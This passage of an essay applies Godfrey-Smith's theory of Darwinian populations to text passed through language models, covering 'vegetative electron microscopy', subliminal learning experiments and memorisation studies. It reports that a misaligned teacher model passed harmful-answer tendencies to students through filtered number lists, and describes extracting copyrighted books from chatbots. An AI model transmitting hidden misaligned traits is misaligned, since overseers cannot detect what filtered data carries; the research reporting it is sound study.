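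Godfrey-Smith scores populations from 0 to 1 on a set of parameters, which gives each population a position in an imaginary space. Paradigm cases lie in the corner where the scores are high, as Massimo Pigliucci's review of *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection* explains. Some of the parameters may be impossible to measure, but Queller thinks they are still useful for thinking about selection.

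*H* is the fidelity of heredity. It is very high for genes, which mutate perhaps once in a million replications, but the earliest self-copying molecules must have been in danger of an error catastrophe. H can also be too high, because perfect inheritance would never produce a new variant. H isn't quite the same as heritability, the slope that predicts offspring from parents. In a colony of identical bacteria, every cell copies its DNA almost perfectly, but the parents don't differ, so the slope can't be calculated. The colony lacks *V*, the abundance of variation. V is also low among the cells of a human body, which all descend from one fertilised egg, and high in most wild populations that reproduce sexually.

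*α* (alpha) measures competition, or how far one individual's reproduction reduces the prospects of the others. Possums on Black Mountain in Canberra compete with one another but rarely interact with those on nearby Mount Ainslie, because part of the city lies between them. If α is high, an unusually fit newcomer affects the whole population. Sterelny considers the parameter a rough first attempt. In a large forest, each tree competes with its neighbours, and they compete with theirs, but two trees a kilometre apart have almost no effect on each other.

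*C*, for continuity, is the smoothness of the *fitness landscape*, an imaginary terrain in which similar organisms are close together and height represents fitness. If C is high, small changes in form make small differences to fitness. A slightly sharper eye is slightly more useful, for example, so selection can improve eyesight step by step. If C is low, nearly identical organisms differ greatly in fitness, and the population can get stuck on a low peak because every path to a higher one passes through less fit forms.

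*S* measures how far differences in reproduction depend on the *intrinsic* features of individuals, meaning those that don't depend on the existence or arrangement of anything else. Chemical composition is an intrinsic feature, unlike being somebody's cousin. If lightning kills one of two nearly identical animals and the other raises a large family, *S* is low. Godfrey-Smith allows that an extrinsic feature can be heritable, but he doubts that it can lead to much evolutionary change. For example, possums in a favourable patch of forest do well and their young grow up nearby, so over time more of the population lives there, but this doesn't improve the possums' own traits.

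Sterelny isn't persuaded that intrinsic features deserve this special status. A beaver with a deep, secure pond does better than one without, and dam-building must have evolved through such differences, even though the pond isn't an intrinsic feature of the beaver. Godfrey-Smith could answer that the inclination to build is intrinsic, as he says of a rat's food preferences, even though the rat's early experience shapes them. Sterelny's own repair, which looks at what *causes* offspring to resemble their parents, seems better. Selection can produce evolutionary change if the cause lies within the parents and offspring, but not much change if they are alike only because the same outside conditions keep acting on both.

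The other three parameters concern reproduction in individuals made of smaller living parts. *B* measures the reproductive bottleneck, the narrowing between a parent and its offspring. Humans have the tightest kind, a single cell, so a mutation in that cell reaches the whole new body and can alter its design from the start. An aspen that spreads by sending up shoots from its roots scores lower because each shoot starts from many cells, which may carry different mutations. *G* measures reproductive specialisation. In mammals, only the *germ line*, the cells that give rise to eggs and sperm, can contribute to the next generation. Plants score lower because they don't set such cells aside early in life, and many different branches can produce seeds. *I* measures integration, which covers the division of labour among the parts and their dependence on one another. A buffalo herd scores low on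 all three because it has little or no bottleneck when it splits, no separate breeding caste, and few tasks that one buffalo does for the rest.

The scores depend heavily on what we count as an individual, as the dispute about genes illustrates. Godfrey-Smith regards most genes as marginal, partly because he thinks there is no definite number of them. The stretches of DNA that selection acts on overlap and lie inside one another. Queller instead counts the smallest site that varies, usually a single *nucleotide*, one of the chemical "letters" of DNA. This gives exact boundaries and an exact count, but it leaves each population with only four kinds of member (A, C, G and T), which makes it hard even to ask whether the landscape is smooth. A letter's success also depends largely on the letters around it, which lowers S.

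Queller's choice also limits what selection can explain. In a population of single letters, selection can explain why some letters are common and others rare, which Godfrey-Smith calls a *distribution explanation*. An *origin explanation*, which covers how a new kind of thing such as an eye came to exist, needs larger individuals, because no new kind of letter can arise once all four are present.

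### Who does the reproducing

Godfrey-Smith distinguishes three kinds of reproducer. A bacterium is a *simple* reproducer because it divides using its own machinery and has no parts that could reproduce without it. Humans are *collective* reproducers because they are made of cells that also reproduce. Viruses and chromosomes are *scaffolded* reproducers because they depend on external machinery to reproduce.

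Queller took "scaffolded" to mean less Darwinian, and objected that cowbirds, which leave other species to raise their young, are no less Darwinian than falcons. Godfrey-Smith replied that he had never meant the term that way. He counts HIV, a scaffolded reproducer, as a paradigm case of evolution. Scaffolding only makes the ability to reproduce fragile, since that ability lasts no longer than the external machinery it depends on.

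A parent doesn't have to contribute any matter to its offspring either. A *prion* is a misfolded protein that makes other protein molecules fold the same way. The new prion takes its shape from the old one, but its material was already there. Godfrey-Smith calls this *formal* reproduction and accepts that it can support Darwinian evolution.

Dennett tested Godfrey-Smith's view with a thought experiment in which a couple have their genomes sequenced and a computer program shuffles the two sequences as the production of eggs and sperm would. A laboratory then builds the resulting DNA and puts it into a human egg. Godfrey-Smith agreed that the baby would be the couple's offspring, though he counted the egg donor as a parent too. Dennett thinks the case shows that reproduction is fundamentally a transmission of information, while Godfrey-Smith thinks it shows only that an information-processing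 machine can help to recreate a structure. Both accept that using a computer partway through the process doesn't break the line of descent.

Other well-adapted things have no offspring. Bullhorn acacias grow hollow structures in which ants live, and the ants guard the tree. Sterelny sees the tree and its ants as one adapted unit, and argues that Dawkins and Hull can describe it better than Godfrey-Smith can, because in their view an interactor need not reproduce. Acacias and ants each reproduce, but the ants in a young tree needn't descend from those in its parent, so the two don't reproduce as a unit. Godfrey-Smith answers that two Darwinian populations evolved, each as part of the other's environment, and that the combination is their joint product. This *co-evolutionary* explanation accounts for the unit's design without treating something that doesn't reproduce as a unit of selection.

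Sometimes the partners do fuse. If the ants began moving into their own tree's offspring, and neither side could reproduce without the other, the combination might in time become a Darwinian individual. Single cells went through a similar change when they formed bodies, and as the bodies became better Darwinian individuals, the cells became worse ones. Godfrey-Smith calls this change in the cells *de-Darwinisation*. The ancestors of our cells competed freely. A body starts from a single cell, which keeps V low, and its controls on cell division reduce competition. S is low as well, because a skin cell, however vigorous, passes nothing to the next generation. Its position in the embryo kept it out of the germ line. Cancer cells escape the body's controls and compete again.

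### Which parts of culture are Darwinian

The members of a cultural population can be people who differ in their customs and have children who learn those customs from them, which is ordinary biological reproduction with some teaching added. The members can also be the customs themselves, with each instance descending from earlier ones. Abrantes points out in *Culture and Transitions in Individuality* that Godfrey-Smith allows the same choice at the group level, where the members can be groups of people or group-wide customs such as forms of political organisation.

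Godfrey-Smith illustrates the descent of customs with the example of someone who starts using a record turntable as a musical instrument. A few people see or hear this and take it up. He considers it close to the truth, though not quite accurate, to call the first person's behaviour the parent of theirs.

Whether such behaviours form a Darwinian population depends partly on the rule by which people choose them. Suppose a fisherman has four neighbours. Three use nets and catch five fish a day, and one uses traps and catches nine. If the fisherman follows the rule "imitate your best neighbour", he changes to traps. His new habit then has an identifiable parent, which left an offspring because it worked well. If he follows "copy the common", he uses a net. He gets this habit from the group rather than from any one neighbour, and the size of the catch makes no difference. If he follows "best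 response", he works out what would have served him best given what his neighbours were doing, and the answer might be a fishing line that none of them has tried. Godfrey-Smith argues that imitating the best neighbour can support Darwinian change but copying the common can't. Working out a best response doesn't require a parent, so his habit could resemble a neighbour's just because each of them separately made the same sensible choice.

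Copying common behavior might still help selection act between groups. Abrantes draws on Peter Richerson and Robert Boyd, who hold that such conformity makes the members of a group alike while keeping groups different from each other. Punishing people who break the rules has a similar effect. Groups could then become clearer cases of Darwinian individuals while their members became weaker ones, much as happened with bodies and their cells. Abrantes works this out for only a few of the eight parameters, so the idea remains a suggestion.

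Intelligence makes culture less Darwinian. If people combine too many sources and rework them too cleverly, Godfrey-Smith writes, "the phenomenon will vanish", because the result no longer resembles any particular source. Inequalities of power also make culture less Darwinian. Pigliucci gives the example of a tune that succeeds largely because a record company can pay for distribution and advertising, which is a case of low S. Because so much of social life is like this, Godfrey-Smith doesn't expect Darwinism to unify the social sciences.

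Godfrey-Smith (2012), in *Darwinism and cultural change*, distinguishes three processes that are often all called cultural evolution. *Darwinian imitation* is the spread of behaviours from person to person according to their success. *Cumulative cultural adaptation* is the gradual build-up of good designs in a population. *Cultural phylogenetic change* is the branching of whole cultures, as in a family tree of languages. Evidence for one isn't automatically evidence for the others. For instance, we can't infer from a tidy family tree of languages whether the words in any of them spread by selection.

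In *SFI Cultural Evolution Workshop*, his summary of a 2014 meeting in Santa Fe, he reduced the conditions for culture to three and described culture as more Darwinian when comprehension, centralisation and saltation (change by sudden large jumps) are all low. A hunting bow could meet these conditions if many makers each altered it a little, few understood why it worked, and the better versions spread further. He would keep the word "meme" for recurring cultural objects that people make and use with little understanding. These memes don't have to be replicators, even in a relaxed sense, and people don't have to copy them. Each maker might partly reconstruct the bow from their own habits and expectations, and good designs could still accumulate across the population.

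How much of culture this covers is an open empirical question. Boyd and his collaborators think that individuals understand little of the complex tools they use, so some form of selection must have produced much of their design. Sterelny replies that people often learn skills through teaching and apprenticeship, which involve a good deal of understanding. The more people understand, the more easily good designs can recur and improve without selection. A highly centralised society can also improve by trial and error, but Godfrey-Smith compares it to a single learning animal rather than an evolving population.

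## What would count as an individual, a parent and an offspring

To say which text descends from which, we first have to decide what the members of the population are and what event counts as the birth of a new one. The kettle paragraph allows several choices, because it is at once a document, a collection of strings, a sample of a style and the product of a particular model.

### Documents, strings and habits

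The obvious individual is the whole document. Documents are easy to count, and a new one appears whenever somebody publishes a page or a developer keeps a model's answer as synthetic data. Some documents also have an obvious parent. If a rival shop owner pastes the kettle page into a chatbot and asks for a rewording, the new page descends from the old one, and we can see this without knowing anything about the chatbot's training. When the influence comes through a model's weights, though, a new kettle paragraph has no obvious parent, because thousands of pages about kettles and millions about other things contributed to it. Offspring are also harder to count, because developers' software removes duplicates. A page with fifty exact copies on the web may have only one in the corpus.

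An exact string, or particular run of words, is closer to a gene in Dawkins's sense. Each new occurrence is a birth, and a search program can count them. It is harder to decide which strings to count. A paragraph of 100 tokens contains 5,050 unbroken strings, nearly all of them inside longer ones, so if "rinsing is pivotal" spreads, "is pivotal" spreads with it. Godfrey-Smith met the same problem with overlapping stretches of DNA. Most short strings also have no particular ancestry, because anyone who writes about kettles is likely to write "fill the kettle" without copying it.

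A habit of style, such as briskness or frequent use of "pivotal", is better treated as a trait that documents or models have to different degrees than as an individual. We can measure how common the habit is, but we can't say where one instance of briskness stops and the next begins, so we can't say what would count as a birth.

### Too many parents

Someone who takes the Darwinian reading literally can reply that a text is a scaffolded reproducer. It depends on shop owners, crawlers, training programs and sampling to reproduce, much as a virus depends on a cell, and like a prion it needn't pass any material to its descendants. Abrantes says cultural items seem to fit Godfrey-Smith's categories of formal and scaffolded reproduction quite straightforwardly, although Godfrey-Smith isn't clear about this.

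The comparison with viruses holds for a web page that another site copies, but it works much less well for training. An infected cell uses a virus's genes to make more of that virus, with machinery that would work the same way on a different one. A language model's weights, which it uses to generate new texts, are themselves the result of all the texts it trained on, so we can't easily separate the thing that gets copied from the thing that does the copying.

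Pretraining also resembles the rule "copy the common" on a large scale, since the training program adjusts the weights to favour whatever text usually comes next. Godfrey-Smith objects that this rule leaves a behaviour with no single parent, and the same objection therefore applies to a model's output.

If every document in the corpus is a parent of every paragraph the model writes, then all of the model's outputs have the same parents. This is a more serious problem than having more than one parent, since people have two. Lewontin's heredity condition requires a comparison with unrelated individuals, and no two outputs are unrelated. Heritability can't be measured from the slope of a graph of offspring against the average of their parents either. Every output has the same parental average, so all the points lie on one vertical line.

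Some documents surely matter more than others to a given output, but this version of the objection assumes that they all matter equally. Pages about kettles matter more to an answer about kettles than pages about tax law do. The number of parents that matter also varies with the trait. A model could have learned to number its steps from millions of pages, but if a strange phrase occurs on only a handful of pages, the model can hardly have learned it anywhere else. The objection is therefore very strong against styles and ordinary sentences, and weaker against rare strings. The easiest way to find a lineage of texts will be to follow a phrase so odd that it is unlikely to have been invented twice.

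### "Vegetative electron microscopy"

The best candidate so far is "vegetative electron microscopy", a nonsense phrase that resembles the name of a standard laboratory technique, scanning electron microscopy. Retraction Watch's *As a nonsense phrase of shady provenance makes the rounds* reports that a Russian chemist noticed the phrase in a paper on wastewater and commented on it online in November 2022. Alexander Magazinov, a software engineer who investigates research fraud, then searched for it and found several more papers, most of them with authors from Iran.

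Magazinov guessed that the phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" came from a two-column article published in 1959. In that article, "vegetative", from a sentence about cell walls, is in the left column directly opposite "electron microscopy" in the right, so software that reads straight across the page will join them. Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masr (2025), in *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers*, trace the phrase to faulty scans of two 1950s papers in *Bacteriological Reviews*. They also point to a second origin, an apparent translation error. The Farsi words for "vegetative" and "scanning" differ by a single dot, and two Iranian papers, from 2017 and 2019, used the phrase in English captions and abstracts. By April 2025, Google Scholar listed 22 papers containing the phrase.

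So even a phrase this odd seems to have arisen twice, and a given instance could come from either origin. The phrase in the Iranian papers of 2017 and 2019 can't have come from GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020. Later papers could have repeated the translation error, plagiarised an earlier paper or taken the phrase from a chatbot. Magazinov suggested a mixed route, in which a model picked up the phrase from the scanned article and wrote it into a text that a network of fraudsters then plagiarised.

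To find out which models had learned the phrase "vegetative electron microscopy", Snoswell and colleagues gave them snippets of the original papers to complete. GPT-3 consistently produced the phrase, while the older models GPT-2 and BERT didn't. With GPT-3.5, the phrase was 2.2 times as likely as the best alternative in one example. GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 still produced it. After comparing what is known about the models' training data, the team concluded that the phrase most likely first entered that data through Common Crawl.

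These tests are decent evidence that the phrase went from web pages into GPT-3's weights and that GPT-3 could reproduce it. They're weaker evidence about where the phrase came from, because GPT-2 and BERT are also much smaller than GPT-3 and may have seen the phrase but failed to learn it. The choice of prompts also matters, because a model that completes a snippet of an old paper may have memorised that passage and wouldn't necessarily use the phrase in a new paper about date syrup.

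The tests provide the least evidence about descent from one model to another. GPT-3, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 could equally be siblings or three successive generations. As Freethink's *AI thinks “vegetative electron microscopy” is real* points out, many companies train on Common Crawl because it is free, which could explain why Claude 3.5 also learned the phrase. If each model learned it from the same faulty scans, no model's text influenced what the next one wrote, and the text cycle was not completed even once.

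Two kinds of evidence could distinguish these histories. One is a change to the phrase, such as a new abbreviation, that first appears in a model's output and then in the output of later models. The other is an experiment that trains two models on copies of the same corpus, with the machine-written pages containing the phrase removed from one copy. If the model trained on the reduced copy produces the phrase less often, some of the other model's use of the phrase descends from machine-written text.

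We would also need to decide what counts as an offspring. Every news article that exposes the phrase also contains it, and Snoswell and colleagues warn that a keyword filter would delete their own article along with the bad papers. Their article is an offspring if the individual is the string, but not if the individual is the phrase *used as the name of a real technique*.

### Chatbots that give the wrong name

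A model's description of itself also looks like an easy string to trace. "I am ChatGPT" is short and exact, and it is false when another company's chatbot writes it. Chatbots sometimes make this mistake, and people are quick to infer that one company trained its model on the other's output.

A model's false claim to be ChatGPT is much weaker evidence that it learned the name from ChatGPT's own text than it seems, because the name is common. The developer may have trained the model on ChatGPT's answers, or the corpus may include ChatGPT conversations that users posted online. In both cases the false name descends from ChatGPT's text. But human journalists and bloggers have also written so much about ChatGPT that the model may have learned from them that "ChatGPT" is a likely continuation of "I am an AI assistant called".

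The name may come from a *system prompt* rather than from training. Many chatbots receive one, a set of standing instructions that the operator places before each conversation. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, quote the default one for Alibaba's model Qwen, which begins "You are Qwen, created by Alibaba Cloud". For some experiments they gave the same model a prompt that began "You are ChatGPT, created by OpenAI". If a model repeats a name from such a prompt, the prompt is the parent, and the trait disappears when the operator edits the prompt. There is no obvious way to count these self-descriptions either, since we could count one for each model, each prompt or each conversation.

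### Tracing an output to its parents

For ordinary outputs, the simplest method is to search the training data for the same words. A long match is much stronger evidence of copying than a short one. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023) gives the example of "I mean, it was dark, but", a ten-token phrase that ChatGPT wrote and that also occurs in a training dataset. Its presence in the data is probably not why the model wrote it. A word-for-word match with a long list of one novelist's books is very unlikely to be a coincidence, but several web pages may contain the same list, and we can't tell from the match which of them influenced the output.

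Searching for matches also misses parents. Developers commonly test whether a text was in a corpus by looking for shared *n-grams*, runs of n consecutive tokens. *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025) describes sequences that a model completes word for word even though it never trained on any of their n-grams. The paper also reports an experiment with three texts of about 1,000 characters, too recent for one of the two model families to have seen and very unlikely to be in the other's data. Fine-tuning on material that doesn't count as a copy under the n-gram test can make a model reproduce such a text exactly. A search would find no parent, although the training material plainly caused the output.

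A causal definition avoids this mistake. Text t is a parent of output y to the extent that y becomes less likely if we remove t from the corpus C and train again:

influence of t on y = log p(y | C) − log p(y | C without t),

where p(y | C) is the probability that a model trained on C writes y. This fits Godfrey-Smith's insistence on causes, but it is hard to use. Nobody can retrain a large model once for every document, so researchers estimate the difference from a single trained model, which adds error. Training also involves chance, in the starting weights and the order of the documents, and this can easily alter p(y) by more than one page does. Copies cause another problem. If fifty pages contain a phrase, removing any one of them changes almost nothing, so each page gets an influence close to zero even when the fifty together are entirely responsible.

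To measure how often any of these methods picks the wrong parent, we would need outputs whose parents we already know, and we don't have those for commercial models. Experimenters who make all of the extra training data themselves can come much closer to knowing the parents, and some of their results are hard to reconcile with the idea that texts are the individuals.

### A liking for owls, passed on in numbers

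Alex Cloud and colleagues described *subliminal learning* in 2025, and *Nature* published a later version of their work in April 2026. In the version of the experiment that Nief and colleagues describe, the experimenters give a *teacher* model a system prompt such as "You love cats" and ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers. They keep only the answers that consist entirely of numbers and separators. They then fine-tune an existing model, the *student*, by training it a little further on those answers. They never give the student the prompt about cats. Finally, they ask the student to name its favourite animal.

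According to Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026), students of a GPT-4.1 teacher mentioned its favourite animal or tree more than 60% of the time, compared with 12% for students whose teacher had no favourite. The effect also appeared when the teacher wrote code instead of numbers. When the teacher was *misaligned* (tended to produce harmful answers), its student gave harmful answers too, even though the experimenters had removed numbers with negative associations.

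If texts are the individuals here, the parents are lists of numbers and the offspring are remarks about owls, which don't resemble their parents as Lewontin's condition requires. The resemblance appears only when we compare the two models. This is the best reason to think that the model bears the trait and the text only passes it on.

In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) looked for the trait in the models' *activations*, the intermediate values a model computes as it processes text. They subtracted the teacher's average activations under a neutral prompt from its average activations under the "You love cats" prompt. The difference gave the direction in which the cat prompt pushes the model. Fine-tuning on the numbers the teacher wrote pushed the student in nearly the same direction. When the team removed this direction from the teacher's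 activations while it was writing the numbers, its students picked up almost none of the preference. Reversing the student's own shift removed more than half of the preference.

Cloud and colleagues' theory is that if teacher and student start from the same weights, then under suitable conditions training the student on *any* of the teacher's outputs moves it towards the teacher. Their attempts to pass traits between models with different starting weights failed, which suggested that teacher and student must share a base model. Subliminal learning would then be a sort of inheritance limited to models derived from the same base.

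A shared base helps a great deal but isn't necessary. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, ran the number experiment on small open models from two families, Pythia and OLMo, and varied what teacher and student had in common. For each pairing, they counted the students that favoured the teacher's animal more strongly than every *control* student (one taught by an unbiased teacher).

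| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median rise among those students (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Pythia, same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Pythia, different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Pythia, both different | 19% | 0.8 |
| Same OLMo model | 86% | 9.6 |
| OLMo, different starting weights and corpus | 37% | 2.5 |
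| One Pythia, one OLMo | 14% | 2.5 |

Every row is far above chance. The right-hand column makes the weaker pairings look better than they are, because it leaves out all the students that failed to beat the controls. The strongest transfers between different Pythia models also often needed such long training that the student got worse at ordinary language. So the *Nature* press release's phrase "mainly within the same model" is still a fair description of the number experiments.

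Other teams have found the effect fragile. Many of the experiments use LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones. Nief and colleagues found that the effect disappeared when they trained all the weights, and Blank and colleagues also saw it only with LoRA-style training. Tang and colleagues did see it with full training in a small Pythia model of 160 million weights, so LoRA isn't required, but one result in a model that small is weak evidence about the largest models.

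The wording of the system prompt can matter even more. In one of Nief and colleagues' experiments, Qwen students were trained on numbers from a teacher model that favoured wolves, under a system prompt that called them ChatGPT. When asked for a favourite animal under the same prompt, they named wolves in up to 97.9% of answers. Under a prompt that called them Qwen, they did so in about 1%, compared with 8.9% for a Qwen without this training. The students therefore inherited a tendency to name wolves in a certain context rather than a general liking for wolves.

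The resemblance between teacher and student can also be loose. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) tested 30 animals, 30 cities and 30 colours, and found that students' preference for something related often grew more than their preference for the teacher's favourite. Nief and colleagues noticed that students of wolf-loving teachers often named the wolverine. Heredity doesn't require an exact match, so this might still count as inheritance, but an experimenter who counted only wolves would miss some of what the student had picked up.

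The numbers may also carry more of the trait than they seem to. Tang and colleagues recorded how often a biased teacher began its answers with each number, then built artificial lists by drawing numbers at random with those frequencies, which removed any order or pattern in the teacher's lists. Pythia students trained on the artificial lists still showed 40% to 92% of the original effect, and OLMo students showed 5% to 36%. Earlier teams working with larger models found that shuffling a teacher's numbers removed most of the effect, so the result evidently varies between models. Where frequencies are enough to transmit the trait, the text does carry it after all, but only the dataset as a whole does, because a single list can't show the frequencies.

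In another experiment, the teacher wrote nothing for the student to read. The student continued ordinary documents in its own words, and the training program moved the student's next-token probabilities towards those the teacher gave for the same text. The student still picked up the teacher's preference in 26 of 30 pairs of different models. This is partly easier to explain than the result with numbers, because the teacher's probabilities included those for animal names, and the effect was much weaker in tests that left these out. Still, a student can inherit something from a teacher without receiving any of its text.

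### Models as the individuals

In some respects, a model fits the role of an individual much better than a document does. A training run is a definite event that we can call a birth, and developers usually know which model they started from and which teachers they used. bturtel, writing on the forum LessWrong, claims that AI models "are–or embed–replicators" in Dawkins's broad sense. This is plainly true of a file of weights, because anyone who has the file can copy it perfectly.

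But a student's parents contribute in very different ways. The base model supplies the starting weights, a teacher may supply a preference for owls, and the pretraining corpus has shaped all of these models. How much a teacher passes on also depends on the student. In Tang and colleagues' tests with next-token probabilities, the smallest Pythia model passed its preference to every larger one up to 2.8 billion weights, but acquired little from any of them.

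It is also not always clear how many models there are. Developers save copies of the weights, called *checkpoints*, during training. Tang and colleagues took thirteen checkpoints from a single training run and used each as a teacher and as a student for the others. Some were better at passing on a preference, and others at acquiring one. We could count the thirteen as stages in one model's life, as a tadpole is a stage in a frog's, or as separate individuals. Anyone can copy a checkpoint and train it in a new direction while the original run continues, so each of the thirteen can have its own descendants.

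## How faithfully text is copied through weights

To count as a replicator in the strict sense, a text has to get into a model's weights and come out again nearly intact. Researchers have measured how often this happens, mostly because they worry about models revealing private details or reproducing copyrighted work. Their measurements also show which texts models copy and how accurately.

### Reciting training text on request

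The usual test gives a model the first 50 tokens of a 100-token passage from its training data and checks whether the model writes the other 50 exactly. As *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) recounts, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues reported in 2022 that models recite a text more readily if the training data contain more copies of it, if the model is larger, and if the prompt includes more of the original.

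Most training text fails the test. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) tested OLMo 2 32B, an open model, on 5,000 Wikipedia passages from its public training corpus. The model completed 0.74% of them exactly, compared with 0.02% of similar passages outside the corpus, which it can't have memorised. Lucky guesses make up a much larger share of the matches when the endings are short. With 10-token endings, the model completed 7.54% of the passages from its corpus and 1.84% of the others, so about a quarter of the apparent copies at that length aren't evidence of memorisation.

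Models are much more likely to reproduce text that is repeated many times in their training data. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) reports a search for email addresses from the public email archive of Enron, a bankrupt energy company, which is part of a known training corpus. Of 1,806 addresses that occurred once in the training data, models reproduced 3, or about one in 600. Of 4,422 that occurred at least 50 times, they reproduced 1,191, or about one in four. The rate hardly changed between 1 and 13 occurrences, then climbed steeply. By removing duplicates from training data, developers therefore prevent much of this copying. *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (2025) describes earlier work in which models trained without this step produced about ten times as many memorised tokens.

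An address that appears in hundreds of emails may differ from a rare one in other ways too. Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025), in *Hubble*, avoided this problem by inserting texts into a corpus and choosing the number of copies at random, from none to 256. They trained models with 1 billion and 8 billion weights on corpora of 100 billion and 500 billion tokens. The larger models needed fewer copies to memorise a text. The same number of copies had less effect in the larger corpus, so memorisation depends on how common a text is relative to everything else. The finished model hadn't retained texts that the team inserted only during the first quarter of training, but it recited more than usual when they inserted the texts only during the last quarter.

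Ma, Domingo and colleagues (2025), in *Memorization*, got a Llama 3 70B model to reconstruct *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland* very closely from its first 500 tokens, and found that popular books are easier to extract. This is probably because more copies of them are online. When Wei and colleagues used the same numbers of copies for passages from popular and unpopular books, their smaller model memorised both about equally well, and their larger one memorised the popular ones only slightly better. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) reports that Llama 3 and 3.1 70B appear to have memorised most of several books, but the amount varies widely between books and between models. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, got two commercial chatbots to write over 70% of one novel almost word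 for word on request, although most of their tests on eleven books yielded 10% or less.

Whether a model reproduces a passage also depends on the prompt. In *Is Memorization Context-Sensitive?*, Satvaty, Sharafi and colleagues (2026) prompted three open models with openings of 32, 64 or 128 tokens from 50,000 web passages. Longer openings made the original continuation much more probable. The team then put another document, related or unrelated, before the opening. This hardly ever changed whether strongly memorised passages counted as "exposed", but it did for many borderline ones, and it suppressed them more often than it exposed them. A passage counted as exposed if its 32-token continuation had a probability of at least about one in nine million, so even an exposed passage could be one the model would almost never write.

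### Copying in ordinary use

An extraction test gives the model half of the text it is meant to reproduce, which few users do. Most of what enters the text cycle is written in reply to ordinary requests, and those replies rarely contain long exact copies.

In *Measuring Non-Adversarial Reproduction of Training Data in Large Language Models*, Aerni, Rando and colleagues (2024) gave chatbots thousands of everyday writing tasks, such as travel posts and tutorials, and searched ten terabytes of web text for matches to the output. Depending on the model, 7% to 15% of the output consisted of strings of at least 50 characters that appear word for word in the web text. Fifty characters is only eight or ten words, though, and many such strings are stock phrases. About 2.5% of the replies contained a match of 100 characters, and about 0.01% contained one of 1,000.

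Some of these matches must be coincidences, but not all. People writing on comparable tasks matched the web less, with a median of zero, although a few had evidently plagiarised film reviews. The team also asked the chatbots for news articles about events from before and after their training data ended. Articles about the earlier events contained almost twice as much matching text. Both sets should contain about the same amount of stock journalistic phrasing, so the difference suggests that some of the matches come from memorised text.

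The rates vary a lot with the type of request. Explanatory writing contained three to ten times as much matching text as creative writing, and encyclopedia-style entries averaged more than 27% matching text. These figures may be too low, because the web collection ends in March 2022 and the models' training data includes later text. Current models may also behave differently.

A model can sometimes reproduce memorised text from a short request, without being given a long opening. If a programmer asks for a standard software licence by name, the name is probably enough for the model to identify the text. Nobody can ask for the kettle paragraph this way, since it has no name and hardly anyone has read it.

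### The error threshold

The earlier condition for structures with many parts, w × qⁿ > 1, also limits how long a text can be. The chemist Manfred Eigen derived the underlying result in 1971, when he asked how long a self-copying molecule could be before errors destroyed it. For a text of L tokens that a model copies with accuracy q per token, and whose exact version has a w-fold advantage, the condition becomes

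L < ln w / (−ln q).

At an accuracy of 0.99, a twofold advantage preserves texts of up to about 69 tokens, since 0.6931 / 0.01005 = 69.0. At 0.999, the limit is about 693. Cutting the error rate tenfold therefore raises the limit about tenfold, but raising the advantage from twofold to tenfold only slightly more than triples it.

| Accuracy per token, q | Limit with a twofold advantage | Limit with a tenfold advantage |
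|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 6.6 tokens | 22 tokens |
| 0.99 | 69 tokens | 229 tokens |
| 0.999 | 693 tokens | 2,301 tokens |

A text below the limit doesn't take over the whole population, because copying keeps producing faulty versions. Its share settles at (w × q^L − 1) / (w − 1). With a twofold advantage (w) and an accuracy (q) of 0.99, a text of 50 tokens (L) settles at 21% of the population. With an accuracy of 0.999, it settles at 90%.

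Most of the assumptions behind this simple version of the threshold don't hold in training. It assumes that every text has one parent and that a faulty copy loses the entire advantage. It also assumes that q and w stay constant, that errors occur independently and with equal probability at every token, that lost texts never reappear, and that the population is large enough for chance to be negligible.

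Accuracy varies from token to token. *Memorization Dynamics of Fill-in-the-Middle Pretraining* (2026) measures exact copying by multiplying the probabilities of all the tokens in a passage, and notes that a few low probabilities can make the product very small. For example, suppose a model copies 48 tokens with a probability of 0.999 each, but two unusual names with a probability of only 0.2 each. The average is 0.967. If every token had that probability, the model would copy the passage exactly 19% of the time, but the actual figure is 4%. Errors also aren't independent, because the model bases each token on those before it, so one wrong word can lead it into a different text.

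Some errors are harmless, such as a different word for "rinse" on a kettle page. If only ten of the page's hundred tokens affect its success, the exponent for the part under selection is ten. A lost wording can also reappear without being copied from earlier versions, as the exact guesses at unseen text in Cooper and colleagues' experiment show. Common phrases can therefore survive far beyond Eigen's limit.

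The assumption that q is constant fails most badly. Eigen's molecules copy themselves with the same accuracy whether they are rare or common, but a model learns a text better if the corpus contains more copies of it. The Enron addresses that occurred at least 50 times were about 160 times as likely to be reproduced as those that occurred once. A new wording of the kettle paragraph starts on a single page, so a model will hardly ever copy it exactly, even if the wording is an improvement. It would first have to spread in some other way, such as by people pasting it from site to site, until it was common enough for training to sustain it, as a standard licence already is.

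Training on many copies can also correct errors. Suppose fifty pages contain the same licence, each with a typo in a different place. At any position, 49 or 50 of the copies agree. If the model learns these proportions and always writes the most probable token, it can produce a licence with fewer typos than any of the fifty pages. If it instead samples in proportion to the probabilities, it will introduce typos at about the same rate as the pages. Eigen's model has no such error correction, because each molecule has a single parent and inherits all of its errors.

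So q has no single value, even for one model. OLMo 2 copied a few Wikipedia passages perfectly and failed on nearly all the rest. A passage far below the threshold can still leave a clear trace in the weights. Cooper and colleagues could establish that Llama 3.1 70B had memorised a 50-token continuation from a book even if its probability was as low as 10⁻²⁷ to 10⁻²¹, depending on the book. That is an average probability of 0.29 to 0.38 per token. In practice the model would never write the passage, and no realistic advantage could make up for such a low probability.

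### Blending

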